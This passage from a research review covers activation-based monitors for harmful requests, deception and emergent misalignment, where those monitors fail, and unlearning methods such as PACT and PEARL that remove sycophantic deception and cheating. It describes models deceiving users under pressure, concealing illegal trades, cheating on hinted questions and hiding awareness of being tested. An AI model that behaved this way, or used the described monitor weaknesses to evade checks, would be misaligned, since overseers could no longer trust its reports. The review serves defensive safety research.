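Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested whether monitors can distinguish harmful requests from legitimate work on the same topic, such as spreading malware versus analysing it after an attack. For each of five models, Schwarz built a probe from the difference in means between 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Schwarz used another 100 of each to choose the layer and to set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the harmful scores.

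Language models then drafted pairs of requests with the same topic and similar phrasing, one harmful and one legitimate. Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand and kept 450 pairs in four separate sets. The table gives the results for the primary set of 70 pairs, with the probes and thresholds unchanged.

| Model | AUROC, broad test → matched pairs | Harmful requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged |
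|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 → 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 → 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 → 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 → 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 → 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% |

The monitors caught nearly all the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69–99% of the legitimate ones. On the other three sets, they flagged 47–100% of legitimate requests. Yet they flagged at most 1.2% of the XSTest requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, so a developer who had checked for false alarms only on XSTest would have expected almost none.

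The probes picked up some of the difference between harmful and legitimate requests, since the harmful request outscored its partner in 83–93% of pairs. But even if the harmful request scored higher in every pair, a single threshold might not separate the two kinds of request across topics. For example, a harmful request about malware might score 9 and its legitimate partner 7, while a harmful request about fraud scores 6 and its partner 4. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request would also block the legitimate malware request. Schwarz calls this overlap in scores "entanglement". A direction that mixes topic with purpose would produce it, but it is different from overlap between two trait directions.

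Changing the threshold helped only partly. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some matched pairs and tested them on others, the average of the two error rates (harmful requests missed and legitimate ones flagged) was still 23–33%, compared with 50% for guessing. More flexible probes trained on the original data made the opposite mistake at their own thresholds, flagging at most 21% of the legitimate requests but catching only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

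### How much of the problem comes from the training data

AdvBench and Alpaca differ in topic as well as harmfulness, so a probe trained to separate them can do very well by tracking topic. Text-only classifiers using counts of words or short character strings lost even more accuracy than the probes, with AUROC falling from 0.976–0.987 on the broad test to 0.535–0.567 on the matched pairs. The problem therefore comes at least partly from the contrast between the training datasets and isn't specific to activations.

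Probes trained on matched pairs could tell the paired cases apart. In the three models Schwarz tested this way, probes trained on some of the primary pairs reached an AUROC of 0.980–0.995 on the rest, with an average error of 4–11%. Probes trained on the primary set also scored 0.930–0.982 on two of the other sets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate most of these pairs, but the original probes did not capture it.

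But this doesn't mean the models represent a requester's purpose. A classifier based on word counts reached 0.955 when it too was trained on matched pairs, so wording alone can distinguish most harmful requests from legitimate ones. Language models drafted all four sets, and their requests may share phrasing that real requests lack. An AI judge agreed with 94% of Schwarz's labels for single requests but rated only 72% of the pairs as similarly framed.

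Schwarz also tried probes that account for how activations vary, including a whitened difference in means. They were trained on a separate collection of about 3,000 requests in 43 categories, with no matched pairs. With thresholds also set on separate data, they caught 87–97% of the harmful requests in the primary set and flagged 13–26% of the legitimate ones. On the other sets, they caught 56–91% of harmful requests and flagged 5–14% of legitimate ones. Whitening may have helped by reducing the influence of topic, but the training data, layers and method of combining tokens also changed.

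### What the error rates mean in use

Harmful requests are usually rare, so even a modest false-alarm rate can swamp the real alarms. If a share $p$ of requests is harmful, and the monitor flags a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests on a dangerous topic and 1% of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 70% of the others raises 95 real alarms and 6,930 false ones, so only about 1.4% of its alarms are real. The table compares this monitor with better ones on the same traffic.

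| Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests flagged | Total alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 7,025 | 1.4% |
| 90% | 20% | 2,070 | 4.3% |
| 95% | 5% | 590 | 16.1% |
| 95% | 1% | 194 | 49.0% |

The second row is roughly what Schwarz's whitened probes achieved on the primary set. The 1% figure is an assumption, since these artificial pairs provide no estimate of how common harmful requests are in real traffic.

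An average over all traffic could hide the problem. If these 10,000 requests were part of a million, and the monitor raised no false alarms on the rest, its overall false-alarm rate would be only 0.7%. Almost all of these false alarms would be for requests from people with a legitimate interest in the topic, such as security researchers or content moderators.

How much this matters depends on what an alarm triggers. The monitor in the first row would be a bad way to decide whom to refuse, but it is useful as a first stage that narrows a million requests to about 7,000 for a slower, more careful check.

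### Comparing monitors with the model's own refusals

A model's refusals already signal that a request may be harmful, so an activation monitor should add information beyond them. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested whether monitors do, using 38 of them on 15 open models. The test set had 2,248 requests, reworded so that harmful ones sounded more innocent and harmless ones more suspicious.

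Any monitor can catch more harmful requests by flagging more requests overall, so Mishra and colleagues set each threshold to flag the same share of harmless requests as the model refused, typically about 4.5%. They read the activations either at the last token of the request or at the last formatting token before the reply. One of the monitors, Latent Guard, compares each activation with the average activation for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones.

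| Detector | Harmful requests caught (median) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 32% |
| Classifier using sentence embeddings of the text | 35% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |

Reading activations just before the reply gave the best result in this table. Within a model, the median improvement over refusals was about 7 points, which is smaller than the difference between the two medians. The improvement seems to come from reading the model's decision to refuse, so the monitor isn't an independent check on that decision.

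To test this, Mishra and colleagues looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. For models $A$ and $B$, let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which $A$'s monitor predicts $A$'s refusals on these requests, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for $B$. They then computed

$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

$\Pi$ is zero if both monitors give the same scores based only on the request, because anything that helps one predict its own model's refusals hurts the other equally. A positive value means the monitors follow their own models' decisions. On a set of unmodified requests, the median $\Pi$ for Latent Guard was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. The probability that a reply would begin with a refusal scored 0.45.

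This supports the earlier finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness at the tokens of the request and refusal at the tokens after it. But the two signals aren't equally useful for monitoring. On the reworded requests, every monitor with $\Pi$ of at least 0.25 caught more than the refusals did, and none with a lower value clearly did. Linear probes placed just before the reply got worse when trained on more examples labelled by harm. Their gain over refusals dropped from 8 points with 100 examples per class to −2.5 with 2,000, as $\Pi$ fell from 0.25 to 0.12.

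Some of the improvement is an artefact of how the researchers counted refusals. They searched replies for standard refusal phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. Of 135 harmful requests checked that this method had counted as answered, only 13 received harmful help. But Latent Guard did catch some real failures. In a sample of 12 of the extra replies it flagged, three or four complied fully.

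The probes at the end of the request had one clear success, which came when Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using only harmless requests with alarming words in them. Probes trained on 2,000 examples per class caught about 50 percentage points more harmful requests than the models' refusals did, while a text classifier trained on the same examples caught only 3 points more. At that threshold, however, the linear probe also flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, whereas the models refused about 4% of such requests.

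For harmful requests, a separate safety model seems a better independent check than most of these probes. The result may not extend to deception or resistance to oversight. An activation monitor has more to add when a model deceives its users, because deception gives no visible signal comparable to a refusal.

### False alarms from deception probes

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, tested probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% reduced the share of runs caught to 18.9%.

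The steep fall suggests that a few neutral turns score higher than most of the falsified runs. If scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with the same AUROC would catch about 79% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 71% at 1%. For all three kinds of deception together, the detector did worse, with an AUROC of 0.943, and caught 35.9% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate.

Even a 2% false-alarm rate is high for an agent that takes many steps, because the rate applies to each turn. Over 50 neutral turns, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% if the turns were independent.

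The probes also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed Gemini transcripts. They therefore detected how one model represents another's deceptive behaviour, which is useful for auditing transcripts but doesn't measure the deceiving model's own state.

One reason for the errors is that deception takes several forms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that existing probes flag some honest answers and pick up irrelevant patterns. Using the best single probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. However, tests on artificial data suggest that a developer who knows the type of deception in advance could get close to it.

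The choice of instructions used to create the honest and deceptive examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. A deception probe may therefore perform poorly just because those instructions were poor.

### When the active persona changes the reading

Researchers usually extract trait vectors while the model plays its default assistant role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that when the vectors were extracted under other personas, the direction for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differed from persona to persona, and so did probe performance. A deception probe calibrated on the default assistant may therefore do worse when the model adopts another persona, which is when misbehaviour may be more likely.

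A persona could disrupt a probe in two ways. If harmless readings average 0 and deceptive readings average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless readings and 75% of deceptive ones.

- If the persona raises every reading by 1, false alarms increase to 9%. If it lowers every reading by 1, the monitor catches only 37% of deception. The AUROC stays at 0.98 in both cases, and a new threshold for that persona would fix the problem.
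- If the persona rotates the deception direction by 60° without changing its length or the noise, the average deceptive reading falls to 1.5. The monitor then catches 20% of deception and the AUROC drops to 0.86. No threshold can restore the lost accuracy, so the developer needs a new probe.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default assistant persona to a direction in activation space and finds that models can drift away from the assistant end in some kinds of ordinary conversation, even when the user hasn't assigned a persona. A developer could measure this drift alongside the trait and treat the probe's readings with more caution when the drift is large. The developer should also measure the probe's false-alarm rate on conversations that include such drift.

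### Translating activations into text

Developers have more reason to improve these monitors as models become able to do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

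Anthropic now runs production monitors that build on tools for translating activations into text, though its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many newer techniques as poorly understood.

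*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. The training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as it went on. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

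A description could in principle record both that a request concerns malware and that the user wants to analyse it, whereas a single score on a harm direction combines the two. Matched pairs could test whether descriptions do this reliably. The comparison should include a model that reads only the request, because much of the answer in Schwarz's pairs could be inferred from the text alone.

### Watching seven traits during fine-tuning

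Monitors can also check a model while it is being trained. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tried to detect emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow training. They extracted directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through regular snapshots of each model. If $\bar h^{(k)}$ is the average activation at snapshot $k$ and $d_t$ is the direction for trait $t$, the drift in that trait is

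$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\big)\cdot d_t.$$

The traits overlapped, in that directions for good traits had positive cosines with one another and negative cosines (−0.20 to −0.45) with those for bad traits. A single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation in drift across training runs, and movement along it mostly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. In Llama and Gemma, training on harmless maths problems moved the model in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far.

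Even so, the seven readings together distinguished dangerous from safe snapshots very well. The researchers trained a small predictor for each model on four datasets to estimate from the drift how often the model would give misaligned answers. They counted a snapshot as dangerous if that rate exceeded 6%. On 468 snapshots from three other datasets, the AUROC was 0.989.

| What the monitor used | Dangerous snapshots missed | Safe snapshots flagged |
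|---|---|---|
| All seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| The main axis only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| A persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the overall change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Overlap need not defeat a monitor that has several readings to combine. Suppose training moves the activation by $a$ along one trait direction and by $b$ along another, and the two have a cosine of $c$. The readings are $r_1 = a + cb$ and $r_2 = ca + b$, so

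$$a = \frac{r_1 - c\,r_2}{1 - c^2}.$$

This cancels the overlap exactly but adds noise. If the readings have independent errors of equal size, the error in $a$ is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{1+c^2}/(1-c^2)$. This factor is about 1.4 when $c$ is 0.45, which is probably tolerable for a monitor, but about 7 when $c$ is 0.9.

Undoing the overlap only partly explains the random forest's success. A linear predictor could also undo it, but with the same seven readings it missed 16.6% of dangerous snapshots and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. Unlike the linear predictor, a random forest can respond to particular combinations of readings. These combinations can matter, as in two Llama runs that had drifted equally far along the main axis but gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time.

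Nghiem and colleagues also checked whether the monitor was responding to harmful training specifically or to any training. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and another on safe answers to the same questions. In Llama, the safe training produced 72% as much drift as the dangerous training but only 21% as much predicted misalignment. Across the four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous snapshots and flagged 0.9% of safe ones. This is a harder test than comparing bad medical advice with maths problems, and much closer to Schwarz's test using matched pairs of requests.

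The researchers also replaced the monitor's seven traits with benign ones: verbosity, formality, technicality, humour, concreteness, warmth and creativity. The monitor then missed 36.9% of dangerous snapshots, not much better than the 43.9% it missed with random directions. If dangerous training shifted benign traits in a distinctive way, we would expect the monitor to miss fewer. This is mild evidence against strong entanglement between misalignment and benign traits, although a trait can change without being a good predictor of danger.

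Corrigibility seems to carry some information that the other traits don't. A monitor that used only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made the same decisions on the new datasets as one that used all seven traits. But the most useful traits varied from model to model, and the researchers caution against treating each reading as a clean measure of its trait.

The monitor gives little advance warning. Its first alarm came before the model crossed the 6% line in four of the 24 dangerous runs, at the same snapshot in 16, and afterwards in four. It is mainly useful for showing when a slower behavioural test is worth running. The five false alarms may be less of a burden than they appear in the table, since all of them came from runs that later became dangerous.

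The monitor also needs calibration for the type of training it monitors. When training updated all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, it missed about 22% of dangerous snapshots, although its AUROC stayed above 0.92. The random forest missed every dangerous snapshot when applied without adjustment to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and recalibrating on that model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. Recalibration didn't restore reliable detection for models that were already misaligned when training began.

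A single measurement of a finished model is less reliable. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie in the activations of 14 models, some of which had lost their safety training. Models with greater separation tended to comply less with harmful requests, but the correlation was only −0.55. Thresholds based on separation classified 10 of the 14 models correctly.

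## Removing a disposition after training

Steering can counteract a bad disposition discovered after training, but anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the steering vector. A lasting fix has to change the weights. Nadaf tried deleting a misaligned persona's directions from the weights, with little success, so the main alternative is more training, which researchers call unlearning when it aims to remove something. The training data usually include a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep.

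### Why a disposition is not like a fact

Most unlearning research is about removing facts. A fact has recognisable content, so a method can make the sentences that state it less likely. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, argue that deception needs a different approach, because an honest model needs the same facts as a deceptive one. For example, given a system prompt to please the user and a user's wrong guess about where Concorde was assembled, the reasoning model QwQ-32B gives the correct location in its reasoning but endorses the guess in its answer. Unlearning has to remove the link from that context to that behaviour. The model must keep the fact, and it must still read the context, because system prompts carry legitimate instructions too.

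Unlearning methods designed for facts can fail to remove a disposition. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tried to stop Llama-3.1-8B from being rude when its instructions asked for rudeness. After 30 updates with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a common unlearning method, the model recited far less of its original rude answers, with a measure of recitation falling from 0.219 to 0.042. But its score for avoiding rudeness rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100, because it was now rude in different words. Two other methods scored about 75, but only because they had damaged the model so badly that a judge could assess just 19 of 250 answers in one case and 3 in the other. NPO did better with longer training, scoring 49 for avoiding rudeness and over 99 for avoiding sycophancy in the same model.

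### Contrastive forget sets

Tang and Khanna built forget sets from the deceptions that each model actually commits. They used QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, called R1 below. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put a question $x$ in a context $c^+$ that rewards deception. Usually a system prompt makes agreeing with the user the assistant's main goal, and the user suggests a wrong answer.
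2. Record the model's reasoning and its answer, $y^D$.
3. Ask the same question in a neutral context $c^-$, and record the reasoning $t^H$ and the answer $y^H$.
4. Keep the example only if the neutral answer is right and the pressured answer asserts the falsehood.

A smaller share of the examples came from MASK, a test of honesty in which the model might play a company's spokesperson and face questions about the company's misconduct. The procedure needs no human labels. It produced 1,359 examples for R1 and 2,760 for QwQ, and training used 500 of them.

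The fourth step is meant to separate deception from ignorance but does so imperfectly. When the researchers asked R1 the held-out questions again in the neutral context, it gave mostly correct answers to only 47% of them, compared with 70% for QwQ. Some of R1's "deceptions" may therefore be variation in answers that were never stable. The researchers partly correct for this by not counting a false answer as deceptive if the model also gives it in the neutral context.

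### Suppressing an answer or supplying a better one

NPO makes the deceptive answer less likely than it was in the original model $\pi_0$:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma(-\beta r), \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^D \mid x, c^+)}{\pi_0(y^D \mid x, c^+)}.$$

This formula does not specify what the model should do instead. On held-out questions, R1's rate of deception fell only from 50.4% to 25.0%. QwQ's fell from 66.6% to 2.5%, but most of the answers the researchers checked dropped the false claim and kept the flattering tone.

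Tang and Khanna also give NPO a poor overall score on QwQ, which seems too harsh. Half of their forgetting score depends on a string matcher that gives no credit when an answer names the user's claim in order to correct it. An AI judge that read 40 of the answers rated 31 truthful, compared with 11 from the original model. In R1, however, NPO lowered the number of truthful answers from 18 to 11.

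The alternative is counterfactual distillation, which trains the model to give its own neutral reasoning and answer in the pressured context:

$$\ell_{\text{CD}} = -\operatorname{mean}\,\log \pi_\theta(t^H, y^H \mid x, c^+).$$

This reduced deception to 2.5% in R1 and 0.7% in QwQ, and scores for maths and general knowledge hardly changed.

### Context blindness

Distillation also caused damage that those tests couldn't detect. The models wrote the target answers without seeing the pressured context, so training on those answers teaches a model to reason as if the context weren't there. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness. When a system prompt asked the distilled models to keep something secret, such as a surprise party, they succeeded in only 2 of 30 cases, compared with 27 and 28 for the original models. They often stepped out of their role as a friend who knew the secret and listed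 it among the possibilities. QwQ's compliance with an instruction never to use commas fell from 100% to 20%.

The models could still adapt to some contexts, such as writing fiction, bluffing in games and arguing an assigned side of a debate. The damage also depended on the training examples. A version of QwQ distilled almost entirely on sycophancy examples, with 7 from MASK instead of 90, kept 20 of the 30 secrets. The MASK examples train the model to answer as a generic assistant even when the system prompt gives it a character, which would explain why it didn't account for its role as someone's friend. But in R1, the same change raised the number of secrets kept only from 2 to 5.

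### PACT

Tang and Khanna's remedy, pressure-aware counterfactual training (PACT), has two loss terms. The first keeps the honest reasoning and answer but adds a short acknowledgement $a(c^+)$ at the start of the reasoning. It notes, for example, that the system prompt asks for agreement and that the user has suggested an answer, then resolves to work the question out on its merits:

$$\ell_{\text{aware}} = -\operatorname{mean}\,\log \pi_\theta\big(a(c^+)\,t^H,\; y^H \mid x, c^+\big).$$

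The second term preserves legitimate uses of the system prompt. The original model responds to 390 harmless tasks, which involve formatting rules, characters to play and secrets to keep. The new model learns to give the same response $r$ to system prompt $s$ and user message $u$:

$$\ell_{\text{ret}} = -\operatorname{mean}\,\log \pi_\theta(r \mid s, u), \qquad L_{\text{PACT}} = \ell_{\text{aware}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{ret}}.$$

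The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1. The table gives the results for QwQ, then R1.

| Method | Deception | Secrets kept (of 30) | System-prompt instructions followed | Reasoning mentions the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.6%, 50.4% | 27, 28 | 94.2%, 82.4% | 99.8%, 91.1% |
| NPO | 2.5%, 25.0% | 18, 25 | 96.6%, 82.6% | 99.9%, 76% |
| Distillation | 0.7%, 2.5% | 2, 2 | 74.8%, 54.8% | 34%, 14% |
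| First PACT term only | 0.7%, 4.2% | 9, 6 | 84.2%, 48.0% | 99.9%, 99.4% |
| Distillation plus second PACT term | 0.0%, 4.2% | 26, 24 | 94.4%, 82.8% | 40%, 15% |
| PACT | 1.0%, 2.5% | 28, 25 | 93.6%, 81.4% | 99.4%, 97.8% |

PACT removed as much deception as distillation and kept the use of context close to its original level. The second term was mainly responsible for preserving secrets and instructions. The last column is weaker evidence, because the first term directly trains the model to mention the pressure. Nobody has tested whether a monitor that reads the reasoning would still detect the pressure as reliably. The retain set contains the same kinds of task as the tests, though not the same examples, so PACT might not protect uses of the system prompt that the retain set omits.

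PACT did change one benign behaviour. On questions the models couldn't answer themselves, the rate at which they accepted a user's correct suggestion fell from 82% to 30% for QwQ and from 81% to 25% for R1. This side effect may be unavoidable, because a model that can't answer a question itself can't distinguish a correct suggestion from a false one.

These results cover a narrow part of deception, since most of the held-out questions were trivia questions where the model had a user to please. Tang and Khanna tested wider transfer only with distillation. Distillation roughly halved the rate at which models lied in character on new MASK questions, from 44% to 21% in QwQ and from 35% to 18% in R1. In a simulated trading task, it reduced illegal insider trades, but models that still traded illegally concealed the trades as often as before.

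### How quickly deception comes back

A model that no longer misbehaves may have lost the disposition or may only be suppressing it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tests for this by retraining the model to see how easily the lost material returns. Tang and Khanna did the same, training models for ten steps on deceptive answers to ten questions that the models had not seen during unlearning. On their automatic measure, deception after PACT rose from 2.9% to 71.8% in QwQ and from 6.8% to 77.7% in R1, compared with original rates of 71.1% and 63.1%. Distillation was no more durable, although it survived 100 steps of training on honest answers, so the risk comes more from deceptive data than from further training in general.

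The disposition's quick return suggests that unlearning left it largely in place. As a check, the researchers gave the original models the same kind of retraining, which made them give in on only 44% and 31% of the questions on which they had been honest. But this comparison overstates the difference, because the models were hardest to sway on those questions. A model that had never had the disposition would be a fairer control.

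Looking inside the model is less conclusive for a disposition than for a fact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that a model can stop producing a fact while its hidden activations still encode it, because different parts of the network govern the two. After distillation, probes could still tell pressured from neutral prompts with 93–99% accuracy. But any model that reads its context should keep this information, so its survival doesn't show that the disposition to deceive survived. A change in a late layer is more suggestive. The average projection onto the direction that separates the two contexts went from +176 to −171 in QwQ and from +210 to −126 in R1. It looks as if training added a late correction that a few steps of further training could cancel. The researchers also looked for a signal that predicts when a model will give in to pressure but found no reliable one, even in the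 original models.

One variant of distillation makes removal more durable but reduces compliance with system prompts. Each update simulates 16 steps of an attacker's training and then improves honesty in the attacked model. Training on ten deceptive examples then restored deception to only 4.0% in QwQ and 10.7% in R1. In QwQ, the defence failed when the attacker used 25 examples or tripled the learning rate. Compliance with system prompts was 70.6% in QwQ and 45.0% in R1, compared with 89.4% and 64.2% after ordinary distillation on the same data. Combining this defence with PACT might avoid the loss, but nobody has yet tried it.

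### Practising recovery from a bad start

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for suppressing misaligned behaviour on immediate suppression, durability under further training, and general ability. The researchers first trained models to misbehave in two ways. One was a narrowly triggered behaviour in which the model cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The other was broad misalignment with no specific trigger, which follows training on insecure code.

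To remove cheating, the researchers could write targeted training data, with prompts that contain a misleading hint and answers that ignore it, but for broad misalignment they had to use general safety examples. They tried ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, gradient ascent (which makes bad answers less likely) and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's answers to the same prompt.

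Their own method, PEARL, extends GRPO. It rests on the idea that safety training often changes only the first few words of an answer, so a model that starts badly will carry on badly. PEARL has these steps:

1. Collect bad answers from the misaligned model.
2. Cut each one off at a random point.
3. Have the model being trained write several continuations from each cut-off answer, and several complete answers from the bare prompt.
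4. Reward only the text that the model has just written. For cheating, the correct option earns +1 and the planted one −1.
5. Compare each continuation only with others from the same starting point, using $A = (r - \mu)/\sigma$, where $r$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Then make the better ones more likely.

The last step keeps easy cases, which start from a clean prompt, from outweighing the hard ones. The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-20B. "Recovery fine-tuning" also starts from cut-off bad answers, but trains the model on corrections the researchers supply.

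| Method | Cheating after suppression | After 2,000 cheating examples | Broad misalignment after suppression | After 18,000 insecure-code examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Recovery fine-tuning | 8.4% | 35.4% | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Before suppression, the misbehaving models cheated 70.3% of the time and gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. PEARL also preserved ability well. After the cheating experiment, the model treated with PEARL answered 58.7% of questions without hints correctly, compared with 57.5% for the original model. After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, it cheated 4.1% of the time, compared with 11.1% for a model treated with ordinary fine-tuning.

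Reinforcement learning itself seems to account for most of the durability against broad misalignment. In the table's last two columns, GRPO and PEARL began with a short round of ordinary fine-tuning. Without that round, and with the same number of sampled answers per prompt, misalignment after 18,000 insecure-code examples was 1.5% for GRPO and 0.1% for PEARL. The bad starts still help, but the two methods differ less from each other than either does from fine-tuning.

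Ordinary fine-tuning suppressed cheating for longer than PEARL in one case, the smaller Qwen3-4B. PEARL started with less cheating (1.6% against 3.9%), and the two were level at about 7.5% after training on 500 cheating examples, but fine-tuning was clearly better after 2,000. He et al. suggest that fine-tuning benefits from data aimed directly at the hint. That can't be the full explanation, because the same data didn't give fine-tuning an advantage in the larger model. Ability also needs its own test, because gradient ascent reduced Qwen3-4B's cheating to 0.6% but left it answering under 1% of the questions with hints correctly.

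The original GPT-OSS-20B, which had never been misaligned, reached 26.5% misalignment after training on the same 18,000 insecure-code examples. If PEARL had only removed the disposition, the treated model should have been about as easy to corrupt as the original. It was harder to corrupt, so PEARL seems to have added resistance. A developer would welcome that resistance, but it doesn't show how much of the original disposition remains.

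PEARL's durability can't be compared directly with PACT's, because Tang and Khanna retrained their models on examples of the behaviour they had removed and used a learning rate five times as high. At that rate, every method in the cheating experiment degraded substantially.

### Different objectives for knowledge and behaviour

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, compared the removal of dangerous knowledge with the removal of toxic language in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. A common method for knowledge pushes the activations $h$ for dangerous text towards a fixed random vector $c\,u$, which scrambles the information:

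$$L_{\text{knowledge}} = \operatorname{mean}\,\|h - c\,u\|^2.$$

The researchers' version of this objective, which matches the direction of the vector and ignores its length, reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. They then trained a probe for toxicity at each of nine layers and penalised the activations' reading along each probe's direction $d_i$:

$$L_{\text{toxicity}} = \operatorname{mean}\,\sum_i (h_i \cdot d_i)^2.$$

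This reduced toxicity by 6–24%. The toxicity directions at different layers mostly had cosine similarities below 0.5 with each other, so one direction couldn't have covered the whole network.

It's less clear that the difference comes from knowledge and behaviour being stored differently, because the toxicity objective also acts on more layers and uses labelled examples to find its target. When Atil and colleagues applied it to only one or two layers of Llama, toxicity stayed near its original level. They didn't report testing the toxicity objective on dangerous knowledge, which would be the natural control. The results support choosing an objective for each job, but the new knowledge objective also failed in Llama, so one job may need different methods in different models.

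Unlearning knowledge can also change a disposition. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random target with a vector for a concept. The forget set contained only technical texts on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but unlearning them also changed how Llama-3-8B responded to ordinary requests. When activations were pushed along a refusal vector, refusals of *harmless* requests rose from 3.8% to 100%, compared with 4.8% after using a random vector. When the refusal component was instead deleted from the activations for hazardous text, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98.1% to 1.9%.

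### Entanglement or shallow training

A disposition's rapid return is evidence of shallow training, but it isn't good evidence of entanglement, because a model could store a disposition separately from everything else and still relearn it quickly. Damage to other behaviour is better evidence if it persists when the training improves. The lost secrets and ignored instructions don't meet this standard, since a better retain set fixed both problems. The reluctance to accept correct suggestions is a stronger candidate, because it appeared after distillation and after PACT.

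Entanglement can cause collateral damage when something is removed from a model, at least when that thing is knowledge. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. For part of the training, biology articles could update only a small reserved set of weights. The longer this lasted, the further apart the activations for biology and other subjects became. They then removed biology knowledge with three standard methods. At the same level of forgetting, the most separated models suffered about a quarter of the damage to other knowledge under two methods. Under the third, they suffered about three-quarters of the damage, a difference within the noise. The models were small, and the special training may have changed more than entanglement. No comparable experiment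 exists for dispositions.

Entanglement and shallowness may also be connected. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) pushed apart the activations for material to be forgotten and material to be retained, which made later unlearning more effective and the forgotten knowledge harder to relearn.

Overlap doesn't make damage inevitable, however. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) proves that a small weight update leaves performance on retained data unchanged if and only if the update is orthogonal to the gradients for those data. If such an update also weakens the disposition, a developer can use it without causing the damage, whatever the angle between the trait vectors. The guarantee covers only small updates and the retained data.

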